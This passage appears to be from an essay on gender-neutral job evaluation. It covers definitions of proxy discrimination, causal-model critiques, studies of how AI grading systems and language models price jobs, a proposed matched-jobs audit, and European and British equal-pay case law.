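Suppose a warehouse pays extra for a job that involves lifting 25-kilogram boxes, and few women do it. The boxes were probably heavy before the warehouse hired anyone, and their weight kept some women out. If so, the lifting affects the share of women in the job, but the share of women doesn't affect the lifting. Lifting is then neither a proxy nor a resolving variable, because both terms apply only to variables that sex composition influences. A pay scheme that rewards lifting also meets the condition for counterfactual fairness, at least with respect to lifting.

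The answer changes if the employer added the lifting requirement to keep women out, or would have bought a hoist if women had done the job. An evaluator could investigate by asking how other warehouses move the same kind of boxes.

Even when a job genuinely demands something, the weight a pay scheme gives that demand may partly reflect gender. The invented council's scheme paid EUR 14,000 for budget responsibility, of which EUR 4,000 came from the low share of women in those jobs. One well-known definition of a proxy would not cover this. *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) reports that Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz count a feature as a proxy when it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected attribute. By this definition, membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease is a proxy for genetic risk, but budget responsibility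 is not a proxy for sex, because it still predicts pay among jobs with the same share of women.

Hellman objects that the definition also misses postcodes in lending, which predict repayment partly through race and partly through income. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compares the definitions in use and treats being a proxy as a matter of degree. That fits the council's case better, since 29 per cent of the weight on budget responsibility came from sex composition. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) points out that, under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, the same feature can be a proxy in one prediction task and not in another, even though its relationship to the group has not changed. It proposes measuring how much each input reveals about group membership, whatever the system predicts. By that measure, lifting would probably count as a strong proxy, even though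 the warehouse job may require it.

### The grade itself

A job's grade depends on its demands and on what employers decided to pay the people who did it. If those decisions took account of sex, the job's sex composition affected its grade. An employer would call the grade a resolving variable, because the system is meant to pay by grade, but a pay-equity researcher would call it a proxy for sex.

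Hellman describes another family of definitions that could help choose between them. She once proposed that a feature is a proxy if it correlates with the protected attribute because of a history of discrimination or injustice, though she has since criticised that account. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson holds a similar view, under which acts of discrimination must have started the causal chain that explains whom the feature picks out. If the invented company set the care rate decades ago at what it thought a woman would accept, the care assistants' grade is a proxy. If the company pays technicians more only because they are scarce, the grade is not a proxy, even though it correlates with sex just as strongly. Johnson's version does not require a present correlation, so the care grade could still be a proxy after men had taken half of the care jobs.

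This is probably the best account for grades, but it needs historical records that many employers no longer have.

Counterfactual fairness gives an odd result when the work has changed along with the workforce. If American veterinary practices cut on-call work because more of their new vets were women, on-call duty is an effect of sex composition, and a scheme that awards points for it is not counterfactually fair to vets. Most evaluators would probably treat on-call duty as a resolving variable and let the job's score fall, because the job has become less demanding.

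### A nurturing rating

If a designer included a rating for nurturing, like the one England and colleagues used, in a pay system, the rating would correlate strongly with the share of women in each job.

If she labels the care rating a proxy, the formula requires that changing the rating never changes pay, so its weight must be zero. At the council, the best-fitting scheme without care pays EUR 28,000 for jobs without budget responsibility and EUR 42,000 for jobs with it. A measure meant to prevent sex discrimination would therefore remove the small amount the council pays for care. The nursery assistant's pay would fall from EUR 30,000 and the home carer's from EUR 32,000, both to EUR 28,000, the same as a records clerk's.

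Hellman's argument explains what went wrong. She holds that calling a neutral trait a proxy means saying that people should treat it like the protected trait, so whether the label is right depends on why that trait deserves protection. Nobody in the debate over equal pay thinks that rewarding nurturing is as bad as rewarding a worker for being a woman.

Labelling the rating a resolving variable works better, since nurturing is a real demand of the job. But using that label would also mean accepting whatever weight current pay gives the rating, which at the council is EUR 6,000 instead of EUR 10,000. Pay-equity researchers suspect that employers pay little for nurturing because it is the sort of thing women do. If they are right, nurturing is neither a stand-in for sex nor a separate demand that merely correlates with it.

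### Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, help make sense of this possibility by distinguishing causes from constituents. A cause comes before its effect, as when a thrown stone breaks a window. A constituent is part of what makes something the kind of thing it is, as two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom are parts of a water molecule. Removing one hydrogen leaves a hydroxide ion, which has different properties and is not a kind of water.

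They apply the distinction to the Berkeley case, where the university admitted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants. They argue as follows.

1. A causal model of discrimination represents sex as one variable and things such as department choice as separate variables that sex influences.
2. The model is useful only if each influence can be changed by itself while everything else, including what the variables mean, stays the same. This property is called modularity.
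3. Sex, as a social status, consists partly of practices attached to it, such as the pattern that more men than women apply to study mathematics.
4. Changing a practice that partly constitutes a status changes the status.
5. Sex and those practices therefore can't be separate variables in a modular model. A question about how women would fare if they applied to mathematics as often as men is a question about a different status from the one that exists now.

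To support the third step, they compare sex with religion. Having Catholic parents might cause someone to be Catholic, whereas believing in the resurrection is part of being Catholic rather than a cause of it. If every Catholic stopped going to Sunday Mass and went to a synagogue service on Saturdays instead, it would be strange to assume that "Catholic" still meant the same thing. But an individual can differ from the pattern without changing it, so the papacy remains Catholic even if one Catholic rejects the pope.

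Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also imagine an admissions officer who rejects applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. Her decision is irrational and unkind, but it is not the kind of discrimination that worries us in the case of sex, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. If people with attached earlobes were steered away from mathematics and into the humanities, rejecting them would be a more serious wrong. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that the groups we protect must have more in common than a bodily trait.

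The paper is about admissions, but its argument also applies to pay. A job evaluator who wants to know what care work would earn if it were not women's work has to imagine the same tasks without generations of low pay, part-time hours arranged around children, or the assumption that women do them by nature. If these things are part of what makes up both gender and care work, the imagined job may be too different from the real one for the comparison to have a clear meaning. The fourth sense of "neutral", in which a job would get the same score had the other sex always done it, would then have no clear meaning either. The 15 male care assistants do not solve this problem, because care work is still women's work when a few men do it.

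The earlobe example is good support for the claim that sex discrimination is a serious wrong because of the wider pattern of disadvantage. It doesn't show that the pattern is part of what sex is, because the pattern could explain the seriousness even if it were only a consequence of how people treat sex. Similarly, governments regulate lead because it damages children's brains, but the damage isn't part of the metal. The comparison with Catholicism is more persuasive, though a religion consists of beliefs and practices more plainly than a sex does.

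### Replies from defenders of causal models

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that researchers can test for discrimination without changing anyone's race or sex, even in imagination. They change a signal of race or sex and see whether the decision changes. For example, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés with names that sounded white or Black, and the white-sounding names brought 50 per cent more calls for interview. The experiment works because employers read the names as signs of race, whatever race turns out to be.

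The experiments that varied a job's title or its stated share of women had the same design, so their results have a clear meaning even if Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right about gender.

Weinberger accepts that such tests are narrow. After the 2016 American presidential debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, academics staged a performance in which a man copied Clinton's words and gestures and a woman copied Trump's. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the original, and some thought he smiled too much. But people judge a smile differently on a man, so a fair test might have needed a man who smiled less, and then changes to other gestures too. Weinberger concedes that when there is no clear limit to which signals need changing, a claim about the effect of gender no longer has a clear causal meaning.

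Care work is hard to separate from gender. A researcher can change the job title and the stated share of women, but a description of washing and comforting residents still suggests a woman, and removing those tasks would make it a description of a different job.

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, argue that a category and its constituents don't have to appear in the same model. If a bird that pecks at anything red pecks at a crimson object, it makes sense to say that it did so because the object was red and also because it was crimson. Red summarises the shades, and nobody needs to change whether the object is red while keeping its shade the same. In the same way, race or gender can summarise lower-level features such as names, appearance and social position, and changing the category means changing enough of those features. A modeller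 has to write down which features count, so other people can dispute the list.

The pay penalty for the council's nursery assistants depends on which list is used. Their job is 100 per cent female, involves care, and pays EUR 30,000. On the narrow list, "women's work" refers only to who does the job. Making it men's work then leaves the care in place, and the council's formula gives EUR 40,000, so the penalty is EUR 10,000. On the broad list, caring is also part of what makes it women's work, so the change removes the care as well. The result is an all-male job without either demand, for which the formula gives EUR 30,000, so the penalty is zero.

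Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that their method still requires such value judgements. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) likewise argues that anyone who uses counterfactual fairness must first choose which imagined worlds to compare. Equal-value laws in effect make this choice for pay by comparing jobs that make equal demands. They hold the care fixed and so use the narrow list. That is sensible, since using the broad list would excuse low pay for care work by comparing it with a job that involves no care. Employers must still decide what counts as a demand.

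The strongest labour-market evidence for Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument may be veterinary work. As the share of women rose, the work changed too, so nobody could observe the old job with a new workforce. But whatever "not women's work" means in theory, occupations do become more or less female, and researchers such as Levanon and colleagues can measure how pay changes afterwards. The argument is therefore a good reason to distrust a precise figure for what care work would earn in a world without gender, but it doesn't show that there is no pay penalty.

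### Whether job worth has a neutral standard

Removing every proxy for gender would not settle what a job is worth. The National Academies' committee thought that no absolute standard of job worth existed, and observed that judgements about what to reward vary between industries and even between firms. The NHS scheme and the EU guidelines, for example, give emotional effort very different weights. Calling a system neutral can therefore mean different things, depending on where its standard of worth comes from.

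The committee held that a job's worth depends on what its employer chooses to reward, as long as the employer rewards it equally whether men or women do the job. On this view, a system is neutral if it applies the employer's standard to every job in the same way. This places few limits on employers, who may still value work with machines above work with people.

The standard does rule out some choices. The hypothetical company that changed three weights passes if it would have done the same for a workforce of male carers, and fails if it wanted to keep the old rate for women. The same software with the same weights could therefore be neutral at one company and biased at another. The standard is also hard to apply to a commercial salary tool, because a tool trained on the pay of thousands of employers blends their choices into a combination that none of them chose.

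**Fair negotiation.** The committee mentions bargaining only in a footnote, where it notes that pay schemes can come from negotiations with unions or from committees with members from every level of a firm. One could go further and hold that a job's worth is whatever a fair process of this kind settles. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, distinguishes the fairness of a procedure from the justice of the resulting distribution. On the negotiation view, worth depends entirely on the procedure.

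One answer is that a system is neutral if it applies terms that the people affected fairly agreed to. Software could not show by itself that the agreement was fair. Someone would have to check whether care assistants were represented, whether they saw the ratings, and whether the union cared as much about them as about its technicians. But people bargain from the positions they already hold. If other employers turn women away, or a town has only one hospital, nurses may accept low pay even in an orderly negotiation. Calling that unfair requires a view about how much bargaining power they should have had.

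If a job's worth is a fact about what it contributes to society, then calling a system neutral is a claim about its accuracy. It means that the system's errors do not favour jobs that men do. This comes closest to what people usually seem to mean by "neutral", and it is the hardest meaning to check.

The committee considered a related standard, a job's contribution to its employer's output, but set it aside because that contribution was nearly always very hard to measure. A hospital would have to work out how much of its output came from nurses, doctors, orderlies and maintenance workers, when people did not agree on how to measure a hospital's output. Better data would not solve the whole problem, because if an operating theatre needs both a surgeon and a cleaner to stay open, each could claim credit for every operation.

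Contribution to society is broader still, because it includes the public benefits of work such as child care. Counting them would probably raise the worth of care, but nobody can say by how much. What parents can pay for a nursery place depends on their income as well as on what the place does for the child, which is a reason to doubt the pro-market argument that prices already measure contribution.

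### Finding bias without a true value

The committee's regression can detect bias against women's jobs without an independent measure of what those jobs are worth, because it uses the employer's own standard. If the regression shows a penalty for women's jobs, the committee reasoned, the employer is in effect basing pay partly on the sex of the workforce.

The regression still depends on judgements about which factors to include. The committee thought that deciding which features of jobs and workers can legitimately affect pay was ultimately a matter of values. An employer that lists "growth potential" as a factor and awards it mostly to men's jobs would reduce the measured penalty without changing anyone's pay.

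The test also can't detect an employer that consistently places a low value on a kind of work. If the council had paid nothing extra for care in any job, and had no separate penalty for women's jobs, the share of women would have made no difference once the regression included care. The council would have done nothing wrong under the committee's standard, but it would have been badly mistaken under the standard of social contribution. Under the standard of negotiation, the answer would depend on whether its carers had a say.

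When a demand occurs only in women's jobs, the regression cannot estimate a penalty, so we can only examine the employer's reasons. Suppose a scheme awards points for noise and dirt because they wear people down. Grief and hostility also wear people down, so the employer must either give points for them or explain the difference without referring to who does the work. This method can show that an employer has not followed its own reasons, which is enough to establish a fault under any of the three standards, but it cannot measure the underpayment.

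## What AI systems do when they see only the role

An employer that grades jobs by hand can explain why it chose its factors and weights, but software that learns from past grades may spread its weights over thousands of small rules that nobody chose. Researchers can still test the software by changing a job description and checking whether the grade changes. So far, most published work instead measures how closely the software's answers match existing grades, pay or opinion.

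### A grading system built from job adverts

*Enhancing Job Evaluation with Data Augmentation and Text Classification* (Jalilian, van Weeren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built by researchers at Leiden University and the recruitment company Randstad. A user pastes in a job description, and the system predicts a standard job title, grade and yearly salary. The researchers started with 235,277 job records from public adverts in Dutch and English. Each record has 60 fields, such as title, required skills, grade and salary. The records contain no CVs or other personal data, so the system sees only the role.

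The most accurate grade model is fairly simple. It looks for 2,000 words and two-word phrases in a description and gives less weight to those that appear in most descriptions. It combines these with other fields from the record and runs them through 500 small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before. It explained 98.7 per cent of the variation in grades (an R-squared of 0.987), and its predictions were off by less than a fifth of a grade on average. The researchers think it did well because adverts contain obvious signs of seniority, such as the word "senior" or a required number of years' experience.

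This result may make the model look better than it is. To show another AI system the format of their training data, the researchers wrote out two sample records, both of which included the job's internal grade. They do not list the grade model's inputs, so these may have included the grade itself or something close to it.

The salary results are harder to interpret. The best model was wrong by EUR 1,587 a year on average, but its R-squared was only 0.041. Jalilian and colleagues say that R-squared often stays low when salaries vary a lot, but for errors of a given size, more variation raises it. Their figures imply that salaries had a standard deviation of about EUR 7,000 in the tests of this model and at least EUR 24,000 in the tests of the neural networks. The researchers therefore do not seem to have tested both kinds of model on the same salaries.

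About 30 HR specialists in Asia, Europe and the United States then tried the system and accepted 90 per cent of its grades. They considered about a quarter of the salaries too low, which the researchers attribute to training data from 2024. The specialists saw the system's grade before approving or rejecting it, and said they no longer had to read descriptions in detail. In earlier experiments, pay professionals gave jobs more points when they knew the jobs paid well, so a suggested grade probably influences people too. The specialists found most of the grades plausible, but they may share the assumptions behind the old grades.

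### What the bias checks compared

Jalilian and colleagues say their system can help reduce bias. They also infer that the potential impact of bias is limited, because the data describe job postings and the model cannot learn sensitive personal profiles. Like the general argument for role-only systems, this one holds for two people in the same job but does not cover how the system grades women's jobs compared with men's.

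The researchers used Google's Gemini model to write about 1,800 artificial adverts for job titles with fewer than 50 real examples, then ran two bias checks on them. One compared the words in the real and artificial adverts and found a divergence of 0.027, where 0 would mean identical distributions. The other found that the two sets had almost the same average length. These checks suggest that the artificial adverts resemble the real ones, but they would not detect bias in the real adverts or their grades.

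Neither check compared jobs by the share of women in them. The researchers could have looked up that share for each of their 321 standard job titles in national statistics, then tested whether titles with more women had lower grades than equally demanding titles with fewer. This would not have required personal data either, since the share of women in an occupation is not information about any individual.

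A model that closely replicates existing grades also replicates any bias in them. If an employer has put a women's job one grade too low, a model that usually comes within a fifth of a grade of the employer's decision will also put it about one grade too low. At the invented company, such a model would keep care assistants in the fifth grade and technicians in the sixth, a difference of EUR 472 a month. But the accuracy of Randstad's model does not show that its grades are biased, because a model trained on fair grades could be just as accurate. Jalilian and colleagues warn that models trained on biased data may worsen existing pay disparities.

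It is also unclear how well the system would grade a care assistant's job. The data contain mostly white-collar jobs, and the model recognises only 2,000 words and phrases, chosen partly by how many descriptions contain them. If words such as "dementia" or "bereaved" are too rare to be included, the model cannot use them. The sample records have fields for managing people, budgets and years of experience, but none for emotional demands. Both samples describe office jobs, and the skills fields could include emotional demands, so this is only a reason to check.

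### Salaries that come with the job title

Language models can also assign a salary to a job without special training. In *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium produced profiles of more than 1.5 million fictional workers in 41 American occupations. The prompt gave only an occupation and asked for a profile that included a name, age, gender, ethnicity and salary, so each worker's gender came from the model.

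The models usually gave nearly everyone in an occupation the same sex. When a model produced both women and men, the researchers compared their salaries. In the official statistics for these occupations, the median gap was $7,592 in men's favour. Three of the models had a median gap of $0, and Gemini's was $750, though a chart caption in the same paper gives $0 for Gemini too. Male software developers, for example, earn about $14,000 more than female ones, but three of the models gave both the same salary. Van der Linden and colleagues conclude that the models largely treat salary as a property of the occupation.

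A system that prices jobs this way removes pay gaps within an occupation because it sets one price for everyone in it, but it does nothing about gaps between occupations. The models ranked the 41 occupations in roughly the same order as official earnings, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.80 (1 would be a perfect match). They probably carried over much of the existing pay difference between women's and men's occupations, though van der Linden and colleagues did not test this directly.

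Using one pay rate per job can turn unequal pay within jobs into unequal pay between them. Suppose the invented company paid men EUR 3,600 a month and women EUR 3,400, whether they were care assistants or technicians. The average care assistant would earn EUR 3,430, because 85 per cent are women, and the average technician EUR 3,580, because 90 per cent are men. A tool that learned from those averages would recommend EUR 150 more for technicians. If the company followed it, the overall gap between women and men would fall from EUR 200 to about EUR 113, and all of the remaining gap would look like a difference between jobs.

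Newer models can match official pay almost exactly when they look it up. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and the price of work* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 by giving it the names of American occupations and asking for their average 2024 pay from an official source. The answers were off by $101 on average, and 99.8 per cent were within 10 per cent of the official figure. OpenAI presents the model as a reliable way for workers to look up national pay. It did not break down the results by sex composition, but errors this small leave almost no room for the model to add bias or to correct any in the statistics. By comparison, the shortfall of roughly 4 to 11 per cent between mostly female and mostly male occupations comes to $2,400 to $6,600 on a salary of $60,000.

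Accurate figures can still help women. OpenAI cites research in which workers who would earn about 10 per cent more by changing jobs expected to earn only about 1 per cent more. A nursery assistant who learns what other work pays may decide to move. But if her employer uses the figure for her current job to set her pay, it will have no reason to ask whether that figure is fair, and the pay it sets will feed into next year's statistics.

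Many users also ask questions that have no official answer. Users in the United States send ChatGPT nearly 3 million messages a day about pay, and some ask about a particular role or employer, so the model has to estimate. OpenAI did not test those estimates.

### What a description tells a model about sex

A role-only system does not see who holds a job, but the description can still contain strong clues about gender. Early evidence came from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts are close together. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) reports that an occupation's relative distance from words for women and words for men tracked the share of women in it. Occupations with about equal numbers of women and men had no measurable bias. As women's share of occupations changed over the decades,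 the embeddings changed too.

Gender and status may be partly separate in online text. In *The presence of occupational structure in online texts* (2020), the positions of occupations closely matched their education and income. Gender formed a separate pattern, strongest for receptionists, waitresses, babysitters, manicurists and hairdressers. A system could therefore learn the link between hairdressing and women without lowering its estimate of what hairdressers should earn.

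However, a system trained on pay can predict it more accurately by using the link. The invented council's consultant left out the share of women, so the scheme gave records clerks and stores clerks the same pay because their jobs had the same factor scores. A model that reads job titles could infer that records clerks are more often women and predict the lower pay that the council actually gave them. It would match the council's pay better than the consultant's scheme did, but it would restore the part of the pay gap that the scheme had removed. A role-only system that reads text can therefore be more biased than a points scheme fitted to the same pay.

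Language models respond to the duties in a job advert as well as the title. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, gave several open models 332,044 Indian job adverts and asked whether to interview "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", who were equally qualified. Only the job text varied in any important way. Llama-3.1 was more likely to choose the woman when an advert mentioned empathy or flexible work, and the man when it mentioned supervision or night shifts. A set of individual words explained nearly half the variation in its choices on new adverts. Its associations overlapped modestly with the words that earlier research had found attract more female applicants.

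The experiment shows that the model connects certain demands with women, but not that it would set lower pay for those demands. The evidence on grammatical gender has the same limit. In languages such as Spanish, the word for a nurse is *enfermera* for a woman and *enfermero* for a man. *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages* (García-Sardiña, Fabregat and colleagues, 2025) tested multilingual models that rank job titles by how well they match a given title. It covered four languages with masculine and feminine forms and found some gender bias in every model's rankings. A system that grades a job by matching its title to similar ones could therefore give two forms of the same title different grades, though nobody tested this.

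A job's link with women in a model's data may also differ from women's share of the real workforce, so official figures are an unreliable guide to what a particular model associates with the job. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026), a model that had not yet gone through the later stages of training gave women a higher share than official figures do in nearly all of 84 occupations. When Gemini invented software developers, 85 per cent were women, compared with 20 per cent in reality.

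In *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), language models rated job tasks without any information about workers. The paper warns that the models might still associate tasks with demographic groups, and that checking one model cannot detect a pattern that appears only in another.

When models do see a person's sex, the results are mixed. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026), saying that a candidate was a man raised the recommended salary by $2,408 on average. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) found in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* that older models hired women more often but mostly offered them lower pay. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), models gave women's names slightly higher scores in a Japanese test. These studies vary the person and keep the job the same, so they do not show how a model values one job against another.

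### Rating worth instead of pay

A designer who doesn't want a system to learn from pay could ask a language model how valuable a job is. *A Technological Construction of Society* (Gmyrek, Lutz and Newlands, 2024), an ILO paper, compared GPT-4's ratings of occupations with those of 2,429 people in Britain. Some respondents rated occupations for prestige and others for social value, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers told GPT-4 to answer as an average UK resident would and had it rate all 580 job titles 50 times on each measure.

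GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.92 for prestige and 0.89 for social value. This agreement does not prove that the ratings are neutral. Gmyrek and colleagues cite research by Lauren Valentino which found that people give more prestige to occupations traditionally held by white men, and a model that reproduces public opinion will reproduce this bias too. de Vries, Hill and Ruis, in *Developing an occupational prestige scale using Large Language Models*, treat such biases as useful for research because they want to measure how society sees occupations. Setting pay with the same ratings would be a very different use.

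The wording of the question also matters. GPT-4's five highest ratings for prestige included a robotics engineer and no nurse. Its five highest for social value included a nurse practitioner and the supervisor of a women's shelter. Five occupations are too few to show a general pattern, but a designer who asks about social value would probably get higher scores for care work than one who asks about prestige.

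GPT-4 also made some errors that could affect care work. It gave lifeguards 45 for prestige, while the public gave them 57, even though its ratings were generally higher than the public's. Its written explanation mentioned that lifeguards don't need advanced degrees. Gmyrek and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may overvalue formal requirements and undervalue an occupation's social role. If so, it could mark down a care assistant who learned her skills from colleagues, as evaluators did when they measured skill by apprenticeships. But GPT-4 rated charity collectors far higher than the public did, so it did not consistently undervalue helping people.

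GPT-4's prestige ratings matched people's least well for clerical workers, with a correlation of 0.68. Many clerical workers are women, but the correlation does not show whether GPT-4 rated their jobs too high or too low. Newer models may behave differently.

### An experiment with matched jobs

None of these studies compares equally demanding women's and men's jobs. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* gave language models suitable inputs, but it studied bias towards AI jobs.

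A direct test would give a system pairs of job descriptions for equally demanding work, with one job in each pair that people associate with women and one that they associate with men.

| Demand | Associated with women | Associated with men |
|---|---|---|
| Calming someone who may turn violent | Care assistant with a confused resident | Custody officer with a drunk detainee |
| Frequent heavy lifting | Helping patients out of bed | Moving boxes in a warehouse |
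| Contact with human waste | Cleaning residents who are incontinent | Clearing blocked sewers |
| Records that others rely on for safety | Keeping medication charts | Keeping maintenance logs |

Each description would cover a whole job, so the researchers would also have to balance its other demands. A panel would rate the jobs on a published scheme, such as the one from the European Commission and EIGE, without seeing their titles or pay. A critic could object that the panel's factor weights determine which jobs count as equal. To address this, the researchers could score every pair under several sets of weights, such as the EU and NHS ones, and keep only the pairs that are about equal under all of them.

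They would then check that the descriptions carry the intended association. They could ask a separate group of people to guess the share of women in each job and, if the system is a language model, ask it the same question.

The simplest comparison changes only the job title, for example by listing the same duties once under "typing supervisor" and once under "office manager". If the system assigns different pay to the two, the job's demands cannot be the reason. In a similar experiment, business students rated jobs lower, but trained evaluators did not.

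The next comparison uses the matched pairs, and each description needs two versions, one more demanding than the other. The researchers would fit this equation to the results:

price = a + b·D + g·W + h·(D × W)

D is the number of evaluation points above a chosen starting level. W is 1 for a job associated with women and 0 for one associated with men. g is the difference in pay between the two groups at the starting level, and h is the difference in how much pay each extra point adds.

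Suppose a system sets monthly pay for a men's job at EUR 3,100 for 500 points and EUR 3,400 for 600, and for the matching women's job at EUR 3,000 and EUR 3,200. If 500 points is the starting level, g is −100 and h is −1, so the women's job starts EUR 100 lower and earns EUR 2 for each extra point instead of EUR 3. Testing only at 500 points would find the lower starting pay but miss the smaller increase per point, which matters more for demanding jobs.

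The researchers need more pairs to detect a smaller difference. If the price differences within pairs had a standard deviation of 15 per cent, the researchers would need about 110 pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average penalty of 4 per cent, but only about 15 pairs for a penalty of 11 per cent. With two versions of each job, 110 pairs make 440 descriptions, which is very little for a computer to process but a lot of work for a panel. Language models also give different answers when a question is worded differently, so the researchers should repeat the test with several prompts.

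If changing the title changes the price, the system is responding to words associated with one sex. If titles make no difference but the matched jobs still get different prices, the system may have learned that care settings pay less. The lower pay could be due to undervaluation or to something else about those settings, such as tight public budgets. If prices don't differ in either comparison, the system's owner has a much better reason to call it neutral than its lack of personal data.

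Outsiders could run this experiment on any public language model. Randstad's system is harder to test because Jalilian and colleagues published their code but not the job records the system learned from. Randstad could run the test itself, or let independent researchers submit descriptions and see the grades the system gives.

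## How the law judges criteria that look neutral

Courts were ruling on criteria that never mention sex long before anyone graded jobs with software. An employer cites muscular effort, weekly hours, length of service or market rates, and the court decides whether that lawfully explains a difference in pay. European courts usually examine how the whole pay scheme works, while American courts usually ask whether the employer meant to pay women less.

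### Muscular effort in a German printing firm

Gisela Rummler worked for Dato-Druck, a printing firm in Oldenburg. The industry's collective agreement sorted jobs into seven wage groups by knowledge, concentration, muscular effort and responsibility. The firm paid her in group III. She argued that she belonged in group IV, mainly because she had to pack parcels weighing more than 20 kilograms. The firm replied that no parcel weighed more than one kilogram and that she belonged in group II.

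The local labour court doubted that the agreement was lawful. *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Lenz* (Lenz, 1986), which advised the EU Court of Justice on the case, reports the labour court's concern that evaluators in practice counted only the heavy exertion typical of men's work. Dato-Druck defended the agreement much as people now defend role-only software, arguing that pay should depend on the work rather than the person doing it, and that muscular effort was a feature of the work.

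In *Rummler / Dato-Druck* (1986), the European Court of Justice partly agreed with the firm. A scheme may reward strength if the job really requires it, even though men on average have more of it. But the scheme as a whole must not discriminate, so as far as the firm's tasks allow, it must also reward other demands for which women may have what *Gisela Rummler v Dato-Druck*, an English summary of the ruling, calls "particular aptitude". The Court left national judges to decide whether a given scheme does so.

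The Court also rejected the local court's preferred remedy, calling a job heavy if it was heavy for women, which would have let more women into the higher groups. The Court objected that this would give the same pay to jobs that take different amounts of strength. It held that basing the standard on the average performance of either sex is itself discrimination, so the strength a job requires must be measured the same way whoever does it.

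The condition for the whole scheme is easy to meet on paper. The invented company's altered scheme still gives 14 per cent of its points to dealing with people, under two headings, compared with 26 per cent under three headings in the original. The company could say that it rewards demands at which women may excel, and the Court did not explain how much weight such demands must carry. Rummler's lawyers would have a better argument in another part of the judgment, which forbids a system that in practice disadvantages one sex in general.

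British law deals with weights more directly. Under section 131 of the Equality Act 2010, a job evaluation system discriminates if the difference between the values it sets on two demands cannot be justified without regard to the sex of the people who face them. The company would have to explain, without relying on who does which job, why responsibility for equipment is worth 228 points and responsibility for people 72. This is close to a test of whether a scheme is independent of who does the work.

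The Court has been more lenient about length of service. Bernadette Cadman, a British health and safety inspector, earned less than men in her grade who had served longer. The European Court of Justice (2006) held in her case that employers can generally reward length of service without justifying it for each job, unless the worker raises serious doubts about whether it improves performance. An employer that uses a job classification system need not show that a particular worker's experience made him better at the job. The Equal Opportunities Commission's advice against defining experience as length of service is therefore stricter than the law.

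### Glasgow's two sets of points

In 1999 Scottish councils and unions agreed to put manual and office workers on a single pay scale and drew up a model job evaluation scheme. Glasgow City Council commissioned its own scheme instead and introduced it in 2006. Eight factors decided a job's grade and basic pay. Separate points for five kinds of working conditions earned extra yearly payments but did not affect the grade. *A Landmark Ruling on the Burden of Proof in Equal Pay* (Romney, 2017), written for the barristers' chambers that represented the claimants, says these payments preserved the pay lead of men who had previously earned productivity bonuses.

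A third payment rewarded unusual working patterns. Action 4 Equality Scotland's *Glasgow* (2017), by the firm that represented most of the claimants, describes a rule that gave seven points, worth £800 a year in 2006, to employees who worked 37 hours a week. The council had put its home carers on 35-hour contracts, so they got nothing, although a proportional payment would have been about £757. A carer who worked 50 hours one week and 20 the next averaged 35 and also missed out. According to Action 4 Equality Scotland's *Why Glasgow's WPBR Sucks (8)* (2018), the hours rule and related overtime practices benefited 98 per cent of male-dominated jobs and 2 per cent of female-dominated ones. These figures come from a campaigner, but Galt's academic history of the dispute, *'Equal Pay or we Walk Away'* (2025), also found that the extra payments disproportionately favoured male-dominated jobs.

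The rule does not mention sex, and a man on 35 hours would have lost the payment too. European law treats such rules as possible indirect discrimination. In *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), a case about part-time workers' pensions, the Court of Justice required the employer to show that its rule met a real business need. However, the court's reasons in the Glasgow case mainly concerned the two sets of points for grades and working conditions.

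Those reasons concerned proof. In Britain, an employer whose valid scheme ranks a man's job above a woman's can block her claim that the two jobs are of equal value. The employment tribunal found that Glasgow's scheme had no precedent, had no independent review, and used no job descriptions or input from employees. It also found no established way of combining the two scores. It upheld the scheme anyway, largely because the women had brought no expert to show what was wrong with it.

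In 2017 the Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court, decided that the tribunal had wrongly put the burden of proof on the claimants. Scottish Legal News' *Glasgow City Council workers win equal pay appeal over job evaluation scheme* quotes the judges as saying that the council was entitled to commission its own design but had to produce evidence that it complied with the law. It was not enough to hand over the scheme and leave the claimants "to pick holes in it", in a phrase Romney quotes. The council's chief executive correctly told staff, in a note published by Action 4 Equality Scotland, that the court had not found the scheme discriminatory. But the council lost its defence because it could not show that the scheme was sound, so the women's equal-value claims could go ahead.

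As a result, more than 8,000 women went on strike in October 2018. According to Galt, a settlement in 2019 paid over £500 million to 16,000 workers, and a second in 2023 came to about £250 million. A replacement scheme took longer. *Glasgow council reaches equal pay deal with unions* (Eichler, 2026) reports that the council agreed a package for union members to vote on in October 2026, twenty years after the original scheme began. Unison, one of the three unions, said it had not accepted the package, partly because some jobs remained unevaluated.

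A British employer that graded jobs with a learned model would face the same problem of proof. Judges expect a job evaluation to be thorough in its analysis and capable of impartial application. Software easily meets the requirement of impartiality, since it gives the same description the same grade every time, but thoroughness is harder. Randstad's system predicts a grade from the words in an advert without first rating effort, skill and responsibility, so a tribunal would probably not accept its grades alone as an evaluation of what the jobs demand. The employer would do better with a separate points evaluation that its workers could inspect.

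### Market pay in American courts

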